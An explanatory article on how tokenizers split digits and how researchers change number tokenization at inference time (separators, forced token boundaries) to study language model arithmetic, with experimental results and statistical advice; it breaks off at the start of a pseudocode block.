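# Changing How Numbers Are Tokenized at Inference Time to Study Language Model Arithmetic

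## How numbers become tokens, and why this complicates the study of arithmetic

Retokenization is a method for studying how language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, do arithmetic. A researcher gives one trained model the same number cut into different pieces and checks whether the answer changes. The method makes sense only because the model receives a number as chunks of text, called tokens, rather than as a row of digits. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these chunks before the model processes it.

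Tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which in many current models has between 100,000 and 200,000 entries. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a row of numbers, and computes with it, as Meister explains in *TokEval* (2026). The vector for 830 need not show that the number contains an 8 or is next to 831. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that models learn these vectors independently of the numbers' values, so any sense of size has to come from how numbers appear in text.

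In each run of the network, called a forward pass, the model takes in all the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An eight-digit answer therefore takes eight passes if every digit is a token, and three if a token can hold up to three digits. The model also writes the answer from left to right, whereas people adding on paper work from the right, so the first pass has to allow for a carry from digits that the model has yet to write.

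### How tokenizers cut digits

Older tokenizers treat digits like any other characters. They use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters as tokens and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. Common strings get their own tokens while rare ones do not, so numbers are split almost arbitrarily. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), the paper that started this line of work, reports that the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a token for 710 but not for 711. That tokenizer tokenizes four-digit numbers in five different patterns. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. Meister suspects that such inconsistency hinders models from learning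 arithmetic patterns that generalize, and scores tokenizers on how inconsistent they are.

Later tokenizers apply a rule before merging. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) describes this rule, called a pretokenizer, as splitting the raw text into chunks that no merge can cross. GPT-2's rule put no limit on the length of a chunk of digits. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI's rule has matched one to three digits at a time, and the vocabulary contains all 1,110 strings of one to three digits. This left-to-right grouping starts at the front of the number and takes three digits whenever it can. Any remainder falls at the end, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0.

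The simplest rule gives each digit its own token. Ten tokens then cover every number, and numbers of the same length always split the same way. But a long number takes about three times as many tokens as it would if its digits were grouped in threes, and Singh and Strouse guess that OpenAI chose groups of three for this reason.

| Scheme | 8302080 becomes | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding, no digit rule | no fixed pattern | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J |
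| Threes from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Llama 3, Motif 3 |
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and 3, Gemini 2.5 |
| Threes from the right | 8, 302, 080 | Arcee Trinity |

Recent papers mostly agree on this list. The entries for GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 follow *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition errors. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as using single-digit tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a newer model, gives a pattern that matches one to three digits, as OpenAI's does.

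A model's family doesn't reliably indicate how it tokenizes numbers, though. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 groups digits in threes. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 groups up to three digits, but *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found one token per digit, plus one for a leading space, in the Phi version it tested. Researchers should therefore run the numbers from their experiment through the tokenizer of the exact model they are studying.

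It is harder to tell how closed models split numbers, because the provider may reveal only how many tokens a text contains. The count is enough for Gemini 2.5, where a number of *d* digits adds *d* tokens, so each digit must be its own token. Claude's method is less certain. Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 under plain byte pair encoding, and Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, an explainer with its own experiments, repeated a rumour that Claude groups digits from the right. Bie and colleagues then found that a *d*-digit number adds ⌈*d*/3⌉ tokens (*d*/3, rounded up) in Claude Opus 4.1. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, saw the same pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026, with the count rising at the first, fourth and seventh digit and so on, and interpreted this as grouping from the start of the number. But grouping from the right produces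 the same counts, and Desyatirikov acknowledges that the counts cannot exclude cuts that move as the number grows, as cuts measured from the right do. Meister and colleagues' reconstruction of Claude's tokenizer also uses OpenAI's digit rule, which makes left-to-right grouping more likely, though the direction is less well supported than the groups of three.

The one clear exception in the table is Arcee's open-weight Trinity family, which groups digits from the right. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for this choice. Grouping from the right requires knowing where the number ends before making the first cut. Trinity's first rule for this looked ahead through the digits, and on documents with very long digit strings it took minutes for a single sample. The replacement splits off the one or two leftover digits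 at the front and then cuts the rest into groups of three.

### One sum under two groupings

Singh and Strouse illustrate the difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

| | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second addend | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Each answer token on the right-hand side is the sum of the two tokens above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831, and 080 + 456 = 536.

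On the left-hand side, none of this works for the first two tokens. The first answer token is 118, but 830 + 352 is 1182. Getting 118 requires adding only the first two digits of each token, 83 and 35. The second answer token, 315, requires adding 020 (the last digit of 830 and the first two of 208) to 294 (the matching digits of the other number), which gives 314, and then adding a carried 1. The carry comes from 80 + 56 = 136, and the digits of both 80 and 56 are split across two tokens. The final answer token, 36, is the last two digits of 136.

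The trouble arises because the answer has eight digits and the addends have seven, a case known as a length mismatch. Every token boundary in the answer therefore falls one place away from the boundaries in the addends. When an *n*-digit number is grouped from the left, its first token is in units of 10^(*n*−3), so 830 is in ten-thousands and 118 is in hundred-thousands. When a number is grouped from the right, the last token is always in ones and the token before it in thousands, however long the number is.

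Left-to-right grouping sometimes keeps the tokens aligned. If the first addend is 4302080 instead, the answer, 7831536, has seven digits like the addends, and each of its tokens can be computed from the addend tokens in the same position. The last tokens give 0 + 6 = 6, the middle ones give 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 and carries 1, and the first ones give 430 + 352 + 1 = 783. Addends of different lengths, however, can be misaligned with each other as well as with the answer. When a number's length is a multiple of three, the two groupings coincide, which matters when choosing test problems. For example, 999 + 111 has the same addend tokens either way, but its answer, 1110, is split into 111, 0 from the left and 1, 110 from the right.

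Carries between tokens can still occur when digits are grouped from the right, although the main example has none. In Hugging Face's smaller example, 3789 + 8791 = 12580, the right-hand tokens 789 and 791 add up to 1580, so a 1 is carried to the next token, where 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. Grouping from the right guarantees that the carry goes from one whole token to the next, as it goes from column to column on paper.

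A network could in principle learn the regrouping needed when digits are grouped from the left, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has learned it. In the first such experiment, using commas to force grouping from the right raised accuracy.

### What a wrong digit can mean

Suppose a model with left-to-right grouping answers 11831436, with a 4 where there should be a 5, so the second answer token is 314 instead of 315. Two very different faults could produce this same output. The model may have had all the digits right but dropped the carry from 80 + 56, which would be a fault in computing. Or, on the pass that produced this token, it may have failed to recover the 8 at the end of the token 208 and so had no sign that a carry was due, which would be a fault in reading the number. The last token, 36, may still be right in either case, since it comes from a separate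 pass.

This ambiguity matters little for scoring models, but researchers also use errors as evidence of how models work internally. They disagree about whether a model does arithmetic with a general algorithm, meaning one procedure that gives the right answer for all inputs of a kind, as column addition does, or with a collection of heuristics, rules that each help only on some inputs. (A model could also recall sums seen in training, but there are too many possible sums of long numbers for this to work often.) Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for heuristics in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. One of their examples is a unit inside a model that becomes active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and makes the tokens in that range more likely. This unit alone cannot identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but the model can find it by combining many such rules, perhaps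 including one that depends on the last digits.

Nikankin and colleagues reached this view by examining the models' internals. Arguments based on models' outputs have tended toward the opposite conclusion. Singh and Strouse take very regular errors as a sign of some systematic procedure, since loose matching to remembered problems should produce less regular ones. Bie and colleagues sort wrong answers by whether they fit a slip in column addition, such as a mishandled carry, or one number shifted a few places against the other.

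The two camps' claims partly concern numbers of different sizes. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems in which each operand and the result fit into one token. In the Llama 3 model they studied, this excluded numbers above 1,000, so splits within a number could not play a role. Singh and Strouse used addends of seven to nine digits, which take three tokens each. A model might well follow an orderly procedure from token to token and use heuristics to add each pair of tokens, in which case both camps would be right about the numbers they studied.

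For long numbers, tokenization makes it harder to infer a model's algorithm from its errors. Left-to-right grouping is regular, so the errors it causes will be regular too. Mistakes that cluster at every third digit could reflect the steps of an algorithm or just the places where the tokenizer splits the number. An answer that fits one addend shifted by three places could come from column addition applied to the wrong columns, or equally from a model that doesn't use columns and has lost track of how many tokens the number has. Distinguishing between such explanations requires changing where the number is split and checking whether the errors move with the splits.

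### Why the model should stay fixed

Comparing existing models does not isolate the effect of tokenization on arithmetic. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3 splits them into groups of three, but the two models also differ in training text, architecture and much else. If one adds better than the other, the tokenizer is only one possible explanation. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokSuite* that the role of tokenization is poorly understood because it is hard to isolate. To address this, they trained fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, data, training budget and initialization.

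Experiments of this kind always change something slightly besides the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse had called for one, but noted its cost and the difficulty of matching the training data. Three-digit tokens hold more text than shorter ones, so a model that uses them trains on more text when the number of tokens is the same. Meister and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant and accepted that the amount of text would vary. Hugging Face had a related problem, because a larger vocabulary adds parameters, and changed the number of layers to even out the total parameter counts.

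Even a perfect comparison of models trained with different tokenizers would show only which tokenizer to train with. The two models have different learned weights and may have learned different procedures for arithmetic. A performance gap between them therefore cannot show which procedure either model uses, or whether a particular error came from reading the numbers or from computing with them.

A model's answer depends on its weights and on how the digits are split into tokens. Comparing Qwen2.5 with Llama 3 changes both. Retokenization keeps the weights fixed and changes only the split, so differences in training can't explain a change in the answers. The baseline is the canonical split, which the model's own tokenizer produces. A researcher can depart from it strictly, by passing different tokens for exactly the same characters, or loosely, by inserting commas, spaces or other separators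 that force new splits. The loose version also changes the text, and a comma may carry meaning.

Both versions have a weakness that comparisons between separately trained models do not share. The model learned to read and predict numbers in their canonical split, so any other split is likely to be less familiar. If accuracy falls under a new split, unfamiliarity alone may explain it. A rise in accuracy is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity, because the model has had less practice with the new split.

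## Inserting commas, spaces and other separators

Many commercial models accept only text, so a researcher can't send GPT-4 the number 8302080 as the three tokens 8, 302 and 080, but can write it as 8,302,080. No token in GPT-4's vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so each comma becomes its own token and the digits after it start a new group. Singh and Strouse used this method in their experiment.

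### Setting up the comparison

If a tokenizer takes up to three digits at a time, separators can produce any groups of one, two or three digits, but not longer ones. In 8302,080, for example, the tokenizer still splits 8302 into 830 and 2. For a model that groups digits from the left, the obvious comparison is between the plain number and the same number with a comma every three digits from the right. The test is informative only if the commas move a boundary, so most problems should include an addend or an answer whose length is not a multiple of three.

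The next step is to check that the tokenizer splits the text as intended. For OpenAI's models, researchers can do this on their own computers with tiktoken, a free library. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* explains how to load the right encoding from a model's name. Decoding the tokens one at a time then shows where the text was split. Open-weight models come with their own tokenizers.

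The separator needs checking too, because tokenizers differ in how many tokens they use for it. The thin space that some countries put between thousands takes one token in GPT-4o, two in Olmo 3 and three in Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *1,729 vs. १७२९*). Papers seldom give such details. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models they evaluated tokenize numbers.

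Claude's tokenizer is harder to check because the service described in Anthropic's *Token counting* returns only an estimate of the total number of tokens in a message, not the positions of the cuts. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces these totals offline, displays digits in threes from the right, but totals alone don't show the direction of grouping. In *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, Buckley (2024) instead asked Claude 3 to copy the number 1000 and capped the length of the reply. With a limit of two tokens the reply was 1, and with three it was 1000. (The remaining token is invisible and precedes numbers.) A model that groups from the left would have produced 100 before the final 0. This is more direct evidence than Meister and colleagues' reconstruction, which uses the left-to-right rule, so Claude 3, at least, very probably groups digits from the right.

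The worked examples in the prompt should have the same format as the question. In Singh and Strouse's comma condition, a typical example was a user message reading 3,790,206+6,739,555= with the reply 10,529,761, and the real question followed in the same form. The addends in the examples also had the same lengths as those in the question. The examples show the model how to read the separators and lead it to use them in its answer. If the model leaves the commas out, the answer's digits are grouped differently from the question's, which makes it a different experiment.

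Scoring should compare digits and ignore punctuation. For whole numbers, deleting everything except the digits and any minus sign is enough, so that 11,831,536 and 11831536 both count as correct. This is riskier with decimals, since a comma may be the decimal mark. The raw replies are worth keeping because accuracy can fall for reasons other than bad arithmetic. Reddy and colleagues sort failures into wrong results, right results in the wrong format, disregard of other instructions such as rounding, and no answer at all.

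### The effect of commas on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 random addition problems, ten for each of the nine combinations of addend lengths from seven to nine digits. They had the models always pick the most probable next token. With eight worked examples in the prompt, adding commas to the numbers raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

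The number of examples mattered mainly for the plain format. With one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them. Using eight examples raised those scores by about seven and two points, respectively. Singh and Strouse used eight examples from then on to make the plain format as competitive as possible. They also tried a system prompt telling the model it was an expert at maths problems, which helped slightly with few examples and hardly at all with eight.

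Ninety problems may be a small sample for this comparison, so it helps to use a paired analysis, which gets more information from them than comparing the two percentages does. If each problem appears in both formats, the researcher can count the problems the model solved only with commas and those it solved only without them. Problems with the same outcome in both formats don't show which format is better.

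Singh and Strouse published totals but not these counts. But they describe the later models as tested on the same problems, and elsewhere they compare the two formats problem by problem, so both formats were very probably tested on the same 90 problems. If so, the totals nearly determine the counts. GPT-3.5 solved 68 problems without commas and 88 with them. It failed only two problems with commas, so it can have solved at most two problems only when the commas were absent.

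| | Correct without commas | Wrong without commas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with commas | 66 to 68 | 20 to 22 | 88 |
| Wrong with commas | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Total | 68 | 22 | 90 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability of a count at least this lopsided if commas made no difference. In that case, each problem with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either format. The probability of 20 such problems all favouring the same format is 2 × (1/2)^20, or about two in a million. In the least favourable case, 22 against 2, the probability is about four in 100,000. For GPT-4, the totals are 76 without commas and 89 with them, which means 13 or 14 problems were solved only with commas and at most one only without. In both cases the probability is below one in 1,000. These results make luck in the choice of problems an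 implausible explanation, though they don't show why commas helped.

Pairing matters more when both scores are high, as they are for recent models. Suppose a model solves 980 of 1,000 problems without commas and 990 with them. If it gained twelve problems and lost two, that would be fairly good evidence of a real effect, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If it gained twenty and lost ten, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The researcher can only tell these cases apart by saving the result for each problem.

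The two prompts should also contain the same worked examples, changed only in format. Otherwise a problem may switch from wrong to right because one prompt had better examples. Singh and Strouse noticed that OpenAI's models did not always repeat their answers exactly, even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Running one of the formats twice measures how many problems switch when the prompt stays the same.

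### Familiar commas and extra tokens

English text usually puts commas in long numbers, so commas may help because 8,302,080 is a more familiar format than 8302080, rather than because they change where the tokens begin and end. To test this, Singh and Strouse replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash, as in 8#302#080. Accuracy depended little on which separator they used. The dollar sign and hash results are the strongest evidence against the familiarity explanation, since some countries separate thousands with spaces or full stops, but hardly anyone uses dollar signs or hashes.

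This control doesn't make the digit tokens any less familiar. Whatever the separator, they are still 8, 302 and 080, the same ones the model met whenever its training text contained 8,302,080. The model may have had a lot of practice adding numbers split this way, and it may be able to use that practice when hashes replace the commas. Singh and Strouse's results therefore count against the comma as the cause, but they don't establish that aligned place values explain the improvement, because practice with these groups of digits could also contribute.

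A separate concern is that commas give the model more tokens to compute with. The model processes every token, and later tokens can use the results, so a longer prompt could in principle allow more computation on the sum. Commas in the answer also add forward passes between groups of digits. Singh and Strouse lengthened the plain prompts in two ways, by adding spaces around the plus and equals signs and by inserting commas counted from the left, which leaves the digit groups unchanged.

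| Format | The question in the prompt | Tokens in the prompt, with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8302080+3529456= | 195 |
| One space on each side of + and = | 8302080 + 3529456 = | 213 |
| Two spaces on each side | as above, with double spaces | 240 |
| Commas from the left | 830,208,0+352,945,6= | 247 |
| Commas from the right | 8,302,080+3,529,456= | 247 |

None of the longer left-grouped prompts came close to the accuracy reached with commas placed from the right. Placing commas from the left often made accuracy worse than in the plain format. In a few of these answers, Singh and Strouse found the model "correcting" the odd-looking numbers by adding zeros at the end, presumably to fill the last group.

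They conclude that these controls rule out extra computation as the explanation, but each control has a gap. The spaces come before the answer, so they don't add any passes while the model is writing it. Commas inserted from the left do add those passes and match the token count exactly, but the format is so strange that it may hurt accuracy and cancel out a benefit from the extra tokens. Each control partly makes up for the other's gap, and the conclusion is probably right for GPT-3.5.

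The GPT-3.5 result needs rechecking for newer models. Singh and Strouse could point to earlier work in which extra tokens didn't help models without special training, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that extra tokens can now raise the arithmetic accuracy of some models. *Think Fast* (2026), which averaged over many kinds of task, found almost no effect from meaningless extra tokens, although repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Claude's Opus models somewhat. Since the results vary by model and task, a researcher should run the extra-token control on the model under study.

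With open-weight models, researchers can avoid both problems by setting the token boundaries directly, so there are no added characters to control for. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this with ten-digit numbers in Llama 3.1.

### Later models and longer numbers

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on newer versions of the same models. The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 gained as much from commas as the March version had. GPT-4 improved between March and June 2023, and the gap between the formats became small. The gap widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward split, and that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so the size difference was a guess, and the versions may also have differed in their training data.

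Buckley ran a similar test in mid-2024, with 300 problems per model, the same system prompt and eight worked examples. It covered several companies' models and also used much longer numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 7 to 9 digits, plain | 7 to 9 digits, commas | 18 to 20 digits, plain | 18 to 20 digits, commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 72.7 |
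| GPT-3.5 | 50.3 | 97 | 35.3 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 | 98 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 96.3 |

All six models gained from commas. Claude 2.1, whose tokenizer had no special rule for digits and split numbers irregularly, gained the most. GPT-4o gained only about four points on the shorter numbers and seven on the longer ones. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% and 100% on the shorter numbers without any commas. Buckley credits this to their right-to-left grouping, but the newer Claude models differed from their competitors in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that grouping was the cause.

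Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved 50.3% of the problems in Buckley's test and 75.6% in Singh and Strouse's. The model versions may have differed, but the choice of problems probably explains much of the gap. Singh and Strouse traced most of the errors in the plain format to length mismatches, which are sums whose answer is longer than either addend. This happens about 60% of the time when two random addends have the same number of digits, but only about 6% of the time when their lengths differ by one digit. Singh and Strouse used every combination of lengths equally often, so they would have had about 21 length mismatches among their 90 problems, and GPT-3.5 got 22 problems wrong. Buckley drew numbers at random between 1,000,000 and 999,999,999. If every number in that range was equally likely, about nine in ten had nine digits and about half of the sums had a ten-digit answer, which is close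 to the share of problems GPT-3.5 got wrong.

The size of the comma effect therefore depends on the share of sums with a length mismatch as well as on the model, so percentages from studies with different shares aren't directly comparable. Reporting results separately for sums with and without a mismatch avoids this problem.

### Six ways of writing a number

Reddy and colleagues varied the format much more widely. They wrote each of 336 problems in six formats used around the world. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with whole numbers and decimals of up to eight digits. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

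Five of the formats group digits in threes, so GPT-4o receives the same groups of digits in all five and only the punctuation changes. The exception, the Indian format, puts the last three digits in one group and the rest in pairs, a pattern that Reddy and colleagues label 3-2-2. It writes 922436 as 9,22,436, which changes GPT-4o's digit tokens from 922 and 436 to 9, 22 and 436.

The table compares the formats using Reddy and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for the operation, the number of digits, the number of tokens per digit and the type of prompt. The last column converts their coefficients into odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, with the usual English format set to 1. The third column gives each format's share of the formatted numbers they found in samples from four large bodies of training text.

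| Format | Example | Share of formatted numbers | Relative odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63% | 1 |
| Thin spaces, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8% | 0.37 |
| Apostrophes, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 10% | 0.26 |
| Thin spaces, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10% | 0.23 |
| Full stops, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 7% | 0.10 |

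The Indian format's odds fall in the middle of the range for formats that leave the digit groups unchanged. Unfamiliar punctuation alone lowered the odds about as much, so the result is no evidence that changing the groups did any harm. The Indian format also groups digits from the right, which keeps place values aligned, so the new groups should do little damage if alignment is what matters. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because the problems included many short numbers, and whole numbers of up to five digits look the same in the Indian and English formats.

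The models did worst with full stops as thousands separators, even though the apostrophe format is the rarest in the training text, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the ranking. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by full stops often come from internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. The format is also ambiguous, because a model used to English numbers could easily read 4.359 as a little over four instead of four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine.

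These large differences seem to conflict with Singh and Strouse's finding that the separator hardly mattered. The worked examples probably explain the difference. Singh and Strouse gave eight, all with the same separator as the question. Most of Reddy and colleagues' prompts had none, and adding two raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. Naming the separator and the decimal mark in the prompt had almost no effect. Without examples, a separator test largely measures whether the model understands the notation.

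When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, some models did about as well or better with the usual English format as with plain numbers. They see this result as agreeing with Singh and Strouse, but the support is weak because the problems mixed four operations and many of the numbers were too short for a comma to matter much.

Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for doing consistently badly when numbers had separators of any kind, including ordinary commas. Reddy and colleagues note that it was the only one of the four large models to receive every digit as a separate token, and suggest that this contributed. But Gemini receives plain numbers that way too, so single-digit tokens can't by themselves explain why separators made its results worse. Qwen3 4B also receives single digits, and at its best it matched the large models. A more likely cause is trouble with the notation or the instructions,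 since the worked examples removed almost all of Gemini's formatting errors and left mostly arithmetic ones.

### Models in which a separator moves no boundary

Whatever the cause, Gemini's result helps in judging other separator tests. A model with single-digit tokens already splits 922436 into 9, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6. Writing 922,436 adds a comma token but leaves each digit as its own token, so any change in accuracy must come from a side effect, such as the format's familiarity or the extra token. Such a model is a negative control, a case where the proposed cause is absent and the effect should be too.

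The grouping explanation gains support if commas help a model that groups digits from the left but not a single-digit model, and loses support if they help both equally. Commas had large, harmful side effects in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o may not share them, so subtracting one model's change from the other's would not reliably estimate the effect of grouping.

Baeumel and colleagues give a more basic reason why single-digit models are imperfect controls. A model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one forward pass, while a single-digit model produces 5, then 7, then 8, and can use the earlier digits to work out the later ones. In their view, the two models learn different tasks during training. A comma may therefore affect them differently even if it doesn't move any token boundaries in the single-digit model.

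Separators can affect arithmetic even in models that already give each digit its own token, where they don't change how the digits are grouped. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes small models trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model trained with spaces between the digits got 89% of the answers exactly right, compared with 1% for one trained without spaces. The suggested reason is that each space gives the network a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the current one. These models saw the spaces throughout their training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to adding separators to a finished model.

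In Buckley's results, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 92% to 100% with commas. Buckley lists it as grouping digits in threes from the left, but it may use single digits, as do Google's Gemma 2, from the same year, and Gemini 2.5. If so, its eight-point gain had nothing to do with moving digit boundaries, and part of the gain in the other models might not either.

Models that already group digits in threes from the right offer another control. In Arcee's Trinity models, and probably in Claude 3, ordinary commas fall where the tokenizer already splits the number, so they should make little difference. Commas placed from the left should reduce accuracy, because they would break up the canonical groups. Buckley did not test the Claude 3 models with commas, perhaps because they had almost no room to improve on the shorter numbers. There was slightly more room on the 18- to 20-digit sums, where Claude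 3 Haiku scored 94.3%.

The most closely matched control uses the same model on problems where both addends and the answer have nine digits. Grouping the digits in threes from the left or from the right then gives the same groups. In 412305118 + 230914552 = 643219670, for example, commas add tokens and make the numbers look more familiar, but they don't change the groups of digits GPT-4 receives. The weights, training and format are also the same as in the main test, which would not be true of a comparison with a second model. If commas help with seven-digit and eight-digit numbers but not with these, familiarity and extra tokens are poor explanations for the improvement.

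Singh and Strouse included 100 sums of this kind in a larger set of problems but didn't report them separately. They found that commas made little difference when the answer was no longer than the longer addend, a category that includes these sums. This suggests that the comma itself did little to help GPT-3.5, but the model already solved most of these sums in the plain format, which left little room for improvement. Longer numbers would make the control more sensitive, as long as every length is a multiple of three.

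### Recent models, reasoning and tools

Separator tests on the newest models are rare. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes one of the most recent, on Olmo 3, an open model that groups up to three digits per token. It puts a vertical bar between all the digits of the addends to force single-digit tokens, and asks for the answer in ordinary formatting. The prompt explains the notation in one sentence, with the example that 1|2|3 means 123. Reddy and colleagues' results with hints suggest that an explanation may work less well than worked examples, so a drop in accuracy could come from the model misinterpreting the notation.

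Recent models score so high on arithmetic that the effect of commas is harder to measure. Baherwani and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B, given ten worked examples, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right without writing out intermediate steps. Addition is easier, so sums of seven to nine digits may leave too few errors for commas to correct. A useful test now needs longer numbers or harder operations, and many more than 90 problems. Baherwani and colleagues gave every condition the same 1,000 problems, which allows a paired analysis even when few answers change.

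Reasoning before the answer probably hides much of the effect of separators. A model that writes out its working can insert commas itself, or go through the digits one by one, and then compute from what it has written. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 did nearly as well on plain numbers as on numbers with commas when it first repeated the problem with commas. Equal scores with and without commas could therefore mean either that the canonical split causes no difficulty or that the model worked around it while reasoning. For this reason, Reddy and colleagues excluded both step-by-step prompting and tools.

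To test direct answers, the researcher has to turn reasoning off where the provider allows it, ask for only the number, and check that the replies contain no working. Baherwani and colleagues also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

Code tools change the test even more. If the model can run Python, it only has to copy the two numbers correctly, and Python does the addition. A bad split could still cause a copying error, but the score would no longer measure the model's own arithmetic.

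## Forcing token boundaries without changing the characters

With an open-weight model, a researcher can change the split without adding separators by bypassing the tokenizer. The network takes token IDs, the numbers that identify entries in its vocabulary, rather than text, and it will process any list of valid IDs. For 8302080, the researcher can pass the IDs of 8, 302 and 080 instead of those of 830, 208 and 0, which a left-to-right tokenizer would produce. Both lists decode to the same seven characters.

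*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the valid splits of a string *x* under a vocabulary *V* as all the sequences of tokens from *V* that give exactly *x* when joined in order. The canonical split is one of them, and strict retokenization means using any of the others. The definition allows no extra characters or new tokens, so a number can't be split into four-digit chunks if the vocabulary has no four-digit tokens.

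### Counting the possible splits

Suppose a vocabulary contains every string of one to three digits and no longer ones, as OpenAI's recent vocabularies do. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of ways to split an *n*-digit number. The first token takes one, two or three digits and leaves *n* − 1, *n* − 2 or *n* − 3 digits still to split, so

*T*(*n*) = *T*(*n* − 1) + *T*(*n* − 2) + *T*(*n* − 3),

where *T*(0) = 1 and *T* is zero for negative lengths.

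| Digits in the number | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All splits | 7 | 13 | 24 | 44 | 81 | 149 | 274 |
| Splits with as few tokens as the canonical one | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

A problem with two ten-digit numbers has 274 × 274 = 75,076 combinations of splits, far too many to test. The last row of the table matters for choosing controls. Grouping from the left and grouping from the right both use as few tokens as possible. For 8302080, four other splits also use three tokens: 830, 2, 080; 830, 20, 80; 83, 020, 80; and 83, 02, 080. A nine-digit number has no such alternatives, and an eight-digit number has only one. Numbers of seven or ten digits therefore give the most choices for a control with the same number of tokens.

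The formula fails for older tokenizers. GPT-3's tokenizer has no token for 711, so the number of valid splits depends on the specific digits, and the researcher has to look up every chunk in the vocabulary. Chunks that begin with a zero, such as 080, are also worth checking in any model.

The method doesn't work on models whose only number tokens are single digits, because each number then has exactly one split. This excludes the Qwen, Gemma and early Llama models, among others. The same limit can apply to words. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, left Armenian out of some results because many Armenian sentences have only one valid split under Qwen3's tokenizer.

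### Producing a split

Grouping from the right takes a few lines.

```
group_from_right(digits):
    r = length(digits) mod 3
    groups = []
    if r > 0:
        add the first r digits to groups
    for i = r, r + 3, r + 6, ... while i < length(digits):
        add digits i to i + 2 to groups      # counting from 0
    return groups
```

To make every random split of a number into groups of one to three digits equally likely, each possible length for the next group needs a weight equal to the number of ways to split the digits left after it. If the lengths were equally likely instead, a seven-digit number such as 8302080 would be split into 830, 208, 0 about one time in nine but into seven single digits only one time in 486.

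```
random_split(digits):
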